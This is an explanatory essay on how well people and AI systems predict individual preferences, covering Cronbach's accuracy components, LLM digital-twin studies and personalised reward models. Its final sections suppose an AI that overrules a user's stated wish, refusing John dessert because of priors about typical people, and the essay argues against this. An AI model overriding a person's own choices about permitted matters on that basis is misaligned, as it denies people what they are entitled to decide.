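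In studies of empathy, a judge met someone and then filled in a questionnaire as that person would. Researchers scored the judge's empathy or insight by how closely the two sets of answers agreed. Cronbach (1954) showed in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* that such a score combines separate abilities. Part of it reflects how high or low the judge's ratings run overall. Another part, stereotype accuracy, is knowledge of how people on average answer each question. It lets a judge predict that a dinner guest likes chocolate and hates being ignored, and usually be right, without having met the guest. Differential accuracy is knowledge of how people differ from one another on a question.

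In Cronbach's illustration, eight candidates for interviewing jobs interviewed each other and then predicted each other's answers to questions about how it had gone. Their predictions of which questions would get high ratings had an average correlation of 0.74 with the actual ratings. Their predictions of who would give high ratings on a particular question were much less accurate, with correlations that were mostly positive but low. Cronbach acknowledged that eight people were too few to prove much, but the version of the argument he published in 1955 nearly stopped research on the accuracy of such judgements for years.

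He also worked out how far a judge should go in treating people as different. Measure everyone's distance from the average in standard deviations. If s is the spread of the judge's predictions and r is their correlation with the truth, the average squared error is

s² + 1 − 2rs

The error is smallest when s = r. For a judge with r = 0.4, predicting the average for everybody (s = 0) gives an error of 1, and setting s = 0.4 reduces it to 0.84. But if the judge spreads the predictions as widely as people really differ (s = 1), the error rises to 1.2. A judge with real insight into individuals can therefore do worse than one who ignores their differences. Cronbach concluded that a teacher who knows little about individual pupils should probably teach in the way that suits the typical pupil.

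Psychologists now often use a later model by Jeremy Biesanz, which separates the two kinds of knowledge by subtraction. As *Who Did I Swipe On?* explains, researchers subtract the average person's profile from each person's own description of themselves, and what remains is whatever makes that person distinctive. In simplified form, the judge's rating of a person on trait i is

rating = a + N × average + D × (self-description − average) + error

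N measures normative accuracy, or how well a judge's ratings match the average profile, and D measures distinctive accuracy, or how well they capture the ways a person differs from that profile. Suppose people on average rate themselves 5 out of 7 for kindness and 3 for anxiety, while Tom rates himself 5 for both. A judge who gives Tom 5 for kindness and 3 for anxiety has described the average person (N = 1, D = 0). A judge who gives him 5 and 4 has captured half of his difference from the average (D = 0.5).

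*Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* points out that a judge can seem to understand a stranger by using general knowledge alone, because most people resemble the average. Some people are also easier to read than others, a quality that *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* calls expressive accuracy. A fair test of any personalised prediction therefore compares it with a guess based on the average person, and separately checks its accuracy for people who are far from average.

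### What two hours of conversation add

The most thorough attempt to simulate particular people passes this test for some questions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then predicted how each of them would answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The researchers have since revised the work with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. They removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, and asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later to measure how consistently people answer.

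| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting that a person will give the most common answer is 20.2 points less accurate than people are at repeating their own answers. Knowing demographic details such as age, gender and race closes 1.1 points of that gap. The interview closes 10.1 points, and the interview and survey together close 13.5, or about two thirds. A much shorter interview would have captured most of the interview's benefit, since accuracy fell only to 67.1 per cent when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript.

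The choice of baseline matters a good deal. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites the study's original figures, about 85 per cent for interviews and 70 for demographics, measured as shares of each person's own consistency. On that scale, predicting the most common answer for everyone in the revised data would score 75 per cent (59.3/79.5) without any knowledge of the individual.

Park and colleagues also gave the participants five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on both were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions based on demographics and 0.28 for simply predicting the sample's mean. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later, so there was room for better predictions. What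 people said about themselves helped to predict their other answers but not their choices with money at stake, and neither answers nor choices directly measure what they value.

### Digital twins

A simulation of a particular person is often called a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building them, with over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and susceptibility to well-known biases. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share news articles. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The correlation between the two sets of answers on each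 outcome measures how well the twins' answers reflected differences between people.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's usual answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of answers to a demographic sketch raised accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be due to chance, but it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Predictions of 3 and 3 are off by one point for each person, and so are predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair gets the order right. An assistant needs the level as well as the order. To decide what to buy, it has to know whether dessert is worth more than nothing to John,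 and knowing that he likes dessert more than his neighbour does is little help.

The twins also differed from each other less than the real people did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues count this as a distortion and suggest matching the human spread as a benchmark for progress. That makes sense for simulating a crowd, but not for serving individuals. By Cronbach's formula, twins should differ only a fifth as much as people do when the correlation is 0.2, which gives a squared error of 0.96. Widening their spread to match people's would raise the error to 1.6, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting the average for everybody. The spread should widen only as the correlation improves.

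These results look much worse than Park's, partly because the teams measured success differently. Peng and colleagues note that the earlier study calculated correlations across questions for each person, while theirs calculated them across people for each question. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* distinguishes these two measures in research on human judges. A model that gives everyone the average answers can do well on the first measure because some answers are popular with nearly everybody, but it can't tell any two people apart. Another part of the reason is that Park's simulations answered survey questions about attitudes using what people had said about their attitudes, while Peng's twins faced new situations. Outdated models don't seem to be the explanation, since Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did clearly better than GPT-4.1. Building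 the twins on Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, made them worse.

### People far from the average

Average scores can hide large errors about unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave older models, including GPT-4, the Facebook posts of 125 users and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each user. On openness to experience, which is scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average. It was off by 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and by about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Two smaller models that were given no posts were off by 0.47 on average.

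Di Cursi and colleagues mainly compared the models with a random draw from the general population, which missed by 0.68. This comparison favors the models, because when scores follow a bell curve, a random draw misses by 1.41 times as much on average as the mean does. If these users resembled the population, guessing the mean for all of them would have missed by about 0.48. GPT-4 missed by 0.50, so in that case there is no sign that it learned anything useful about openness from the posts.

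Prediction accuracy varies by group. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In Park's data, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 7.9 points with demographics alone and 5.2 points with interviews and surveys. The consistency of the groups' own answers over two weeks also differed by 5.2 points, so part of the accuracy gap may exist because some groups answer more consistently. However, the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points with more information about individuals.

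### A few weights for each user

Twins rely on what a language model can infer from a description of someone. Another approach learns directly from a user's choices. Developers usually train a chatbot with a reward model, a network that scores possible replies and learns to do so from people's choices between pairs of them. A single reward model for everyone can represent only one set of tastes. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume instead that everyone's tastes are mixtures of a few shared components. If R₁(x), R₂(x) and so on are the scores of reply x on those components, user u's reward is

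r(x) = w₁R₁(x) + w₂R₂(x) + …

The method learns the components from many users at once. For a new user, it keeps the components fixed and fits only the weights w, so a few of that user's choices might be enough.

Suppose the components are detail and warmth. Reply A scores 3 for detail and 0 for warmth, and reply B scores 1 for detail and 2 for warmth. A user who weights detail at 0.8 and warmth at 0.2 values A at 2.4 and B at 1.2, and under the Boltzmann rule picks A with probability 0.77. A user who weights detail at 0.3 and warmth at 0.7 values A at 0.9 and B at 1.7, and picks A with probability 0.31. The components are a simple population prior over rewards, and the weights are what the system learns about one person.

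Bose and colleagues used 9 choices for each new simulated user, about 4 for each new user of PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots, and 50 for each new person judging summaries. On PRISM they reported 71 per cent accuracy for new users, compared with 61 per cent for a single reward model. But Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in the released code. The code wrote the preferred reply as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the preferred reply by its punctuation. When they fixed the bug, accuracy in their runs fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the general-purpose reward model that the method started from.

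Eldagla and colleagues then built a version that makes Cronbach's distinction explicit by adding a part shared by the whole population to a personal part to get each user's weights. They could then measure the personal part's contribution by setting it to zero. They tested this version on 200 people with a median of 225 choices each. The shared part raised accuracy from 64 to 67 per cent, while removing everybody's personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For new users, fitting a personal part to 5 choices reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, and even fitting it to 50 choices did not improve accuracy over treating them as typical.

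The method can find personal differences when they are large. Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. They caution that real users may still differ in weaker or less simple ways. All their tests also used one reward model's internal description of each reply, and a model trained to give everyone the same scores may contain little of what people disagree about. It is still unknown how many answers such a system needs from a real person, because no number they tried on these data was enough.

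Results look better with simulated users. Bose and colleagues reported 93 per cent accuracy for new users whose tastes varied most, compared with 86 per cent for a single reward model. But they created those users by mixing ten existing reward models, which is the structure their method assumes. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) gave several methods 50 examples from each of five such users, but two of the methods became less accurate after adapting. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a range of plausible weights for a new user instead of a single set, which is sensible when there are so few answers.

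Shared components can fail to represent unusual users. Bose and colleagues don't allow negative weights, so with a single component their method can't represent someone who dislikes what everyone else likes. In a synthetic population with many such disagreements, Eldagla and colleagues found that this version predicted 51 per cent of choices correctly, barely better than chance, while one that allowed negative weights predicted 89 per cent. A personalised reward model trained on everyone's data also tends to learn the majority's preferences. *PAFO* (2026) addresses this by training the model further on data from minority users, which requires the developers to know who belongs to the minority.

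### What would happen to John

An AI would have little trouble learning the choices of John, the man controlled by a random generator in the discussion of *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, however strange they are, although Armstrong expected it to read him as a "crazy basic human". Suppose the AI starts with odds of a million to one that John is an ordinary person who kills a cat on at most one day in a thousand, rather than someone who does so on one day in three. If he kills cats on three of the first nine days, the odds become about 3 to 1 that he is the unusual kind. After he has done so on six of the first eighteen days, they are about 10 million to 1.

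Because John does each of the three things equally often, an observer who used only the Boltzmann rule would infer that he is indifferent between them, which is about as close to the truth as such a model can get. An AI with a prior over typical values would also assume that people want cats to live. If it fixes the strength of that preference at 5 on the usual scale, it can explain John's record only by giving him an urge of 5 that he doesn't endorse. It would take him for Armstrong's crazy basic human, a man with normal values and a terrible compulsion, and might try to comfort him for remorse he doesn't feel. The mistake doesn't harm this John, since nothing matters to him, and it benefits the cats.

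Now suppose John has only one value, a desire for dessert with a strength of 0.85. He feels no temptation and eats dessert on 70 nights in 100. An AI that assumes he feels the typical temptation of 1.5 will infer that dessert is worth −0.65 to him and that he would like someone to stop him from eating it. Watching him for longer will not correct the error.

If the prior allows people to differ, the AI remains uncertain about how much John values dessert, and watching more of his dinners doesn't change how uncertain it is. Suppose the value of dessert averages −0.65 across the population, with a standard deviation of 1, and temptation independently averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The AI learns that John's two numbers add up to 0.85. Its best estimate of his value is then −0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.45, so it gives a probability of about 7 per cent that he wants dessert.

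Current simulations also show little sign of being able to pick John out as an exception. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 experiments on judgement and bias from the Twin-2K-500 data. In one, changing the wording of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their digital twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the bias fairly well. But within each version of the wording, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003. The median across the experiments was 0.028. These correlations don't measure each person's susceptibility directly, because each person saw only one wording. Still, a model that can't predict who will answer differently from the rest is unlikely to identify who is free of the usual temptation.

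### When should John's word count?

The AI could ask John whether he wants the dessert. It would have to interpret his answer, as it does the rest of his behaviour, but the answer would still be evidence if people who want dessert answer differently from people who don't. Suppose, for simplicity, that the AI considers only two values for the dessert, 0.85 (he wants it) and −0.65 (he would rather skip it), and starts with odds of 13 to 1 against his wanting it. John says that he wants the dessert and never regrets it. If 90 per cent of people who want dessert would say this, and 30 per cent of people who would rather skip it, the odds against his wanting it fall to about 4 to 1.

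Asking John again the next day won't help if the same habit produces the same reply. Evidence that could be wrong for different reasons is more useful. For example, John might say the same thing the next morning and also choose a restaurant that serves cake over one with only fruit, which counts in Milli's method as a sign that he isn't trying to avoid temptation. If his two statements and his choice of restaurant are each three times as likely from someone who wants dessert, and their errors are independent, the odds that he wants it become about 2 to 1.

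The result depends on the 30 per cent figure, which nobody can measure without already knowing who really wants dessert. If an AI believed that tempted people deny it as often as everyone else, it would learn nothing from John's denial. He could never change its mind by protesting, because it would treat his protests as typical of someone who is tempted. Designers should be especially wary of a prior like this, because it makes the AI ignore the one correction an atypical person can easily offer.

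The AI should also sometimes do what John asks before it is convinced that he really wants it. If only the dessert matters, serving it is better when the probability that he wants it is above 0.65/1.5, or 43 per cent. After his first answer the probability is only about 19 per cent, so the AI would refuse. But people usually dislike being overruled about their own dinner. If being overruled makes John worse off by 0.5 whichever reading is right, the AI should serve dessert whenever the probability is above 10 per cent, and his first answer is enough. For a drug that would make him worse off by 10 if he didn't really want it, with the other figures unchanged, the AI should give it to him only above 88 per cent. The weight given to being overruled is a normative assumption too, and someone who gave it none would let the AI refuse John dessert because of what other people are like.
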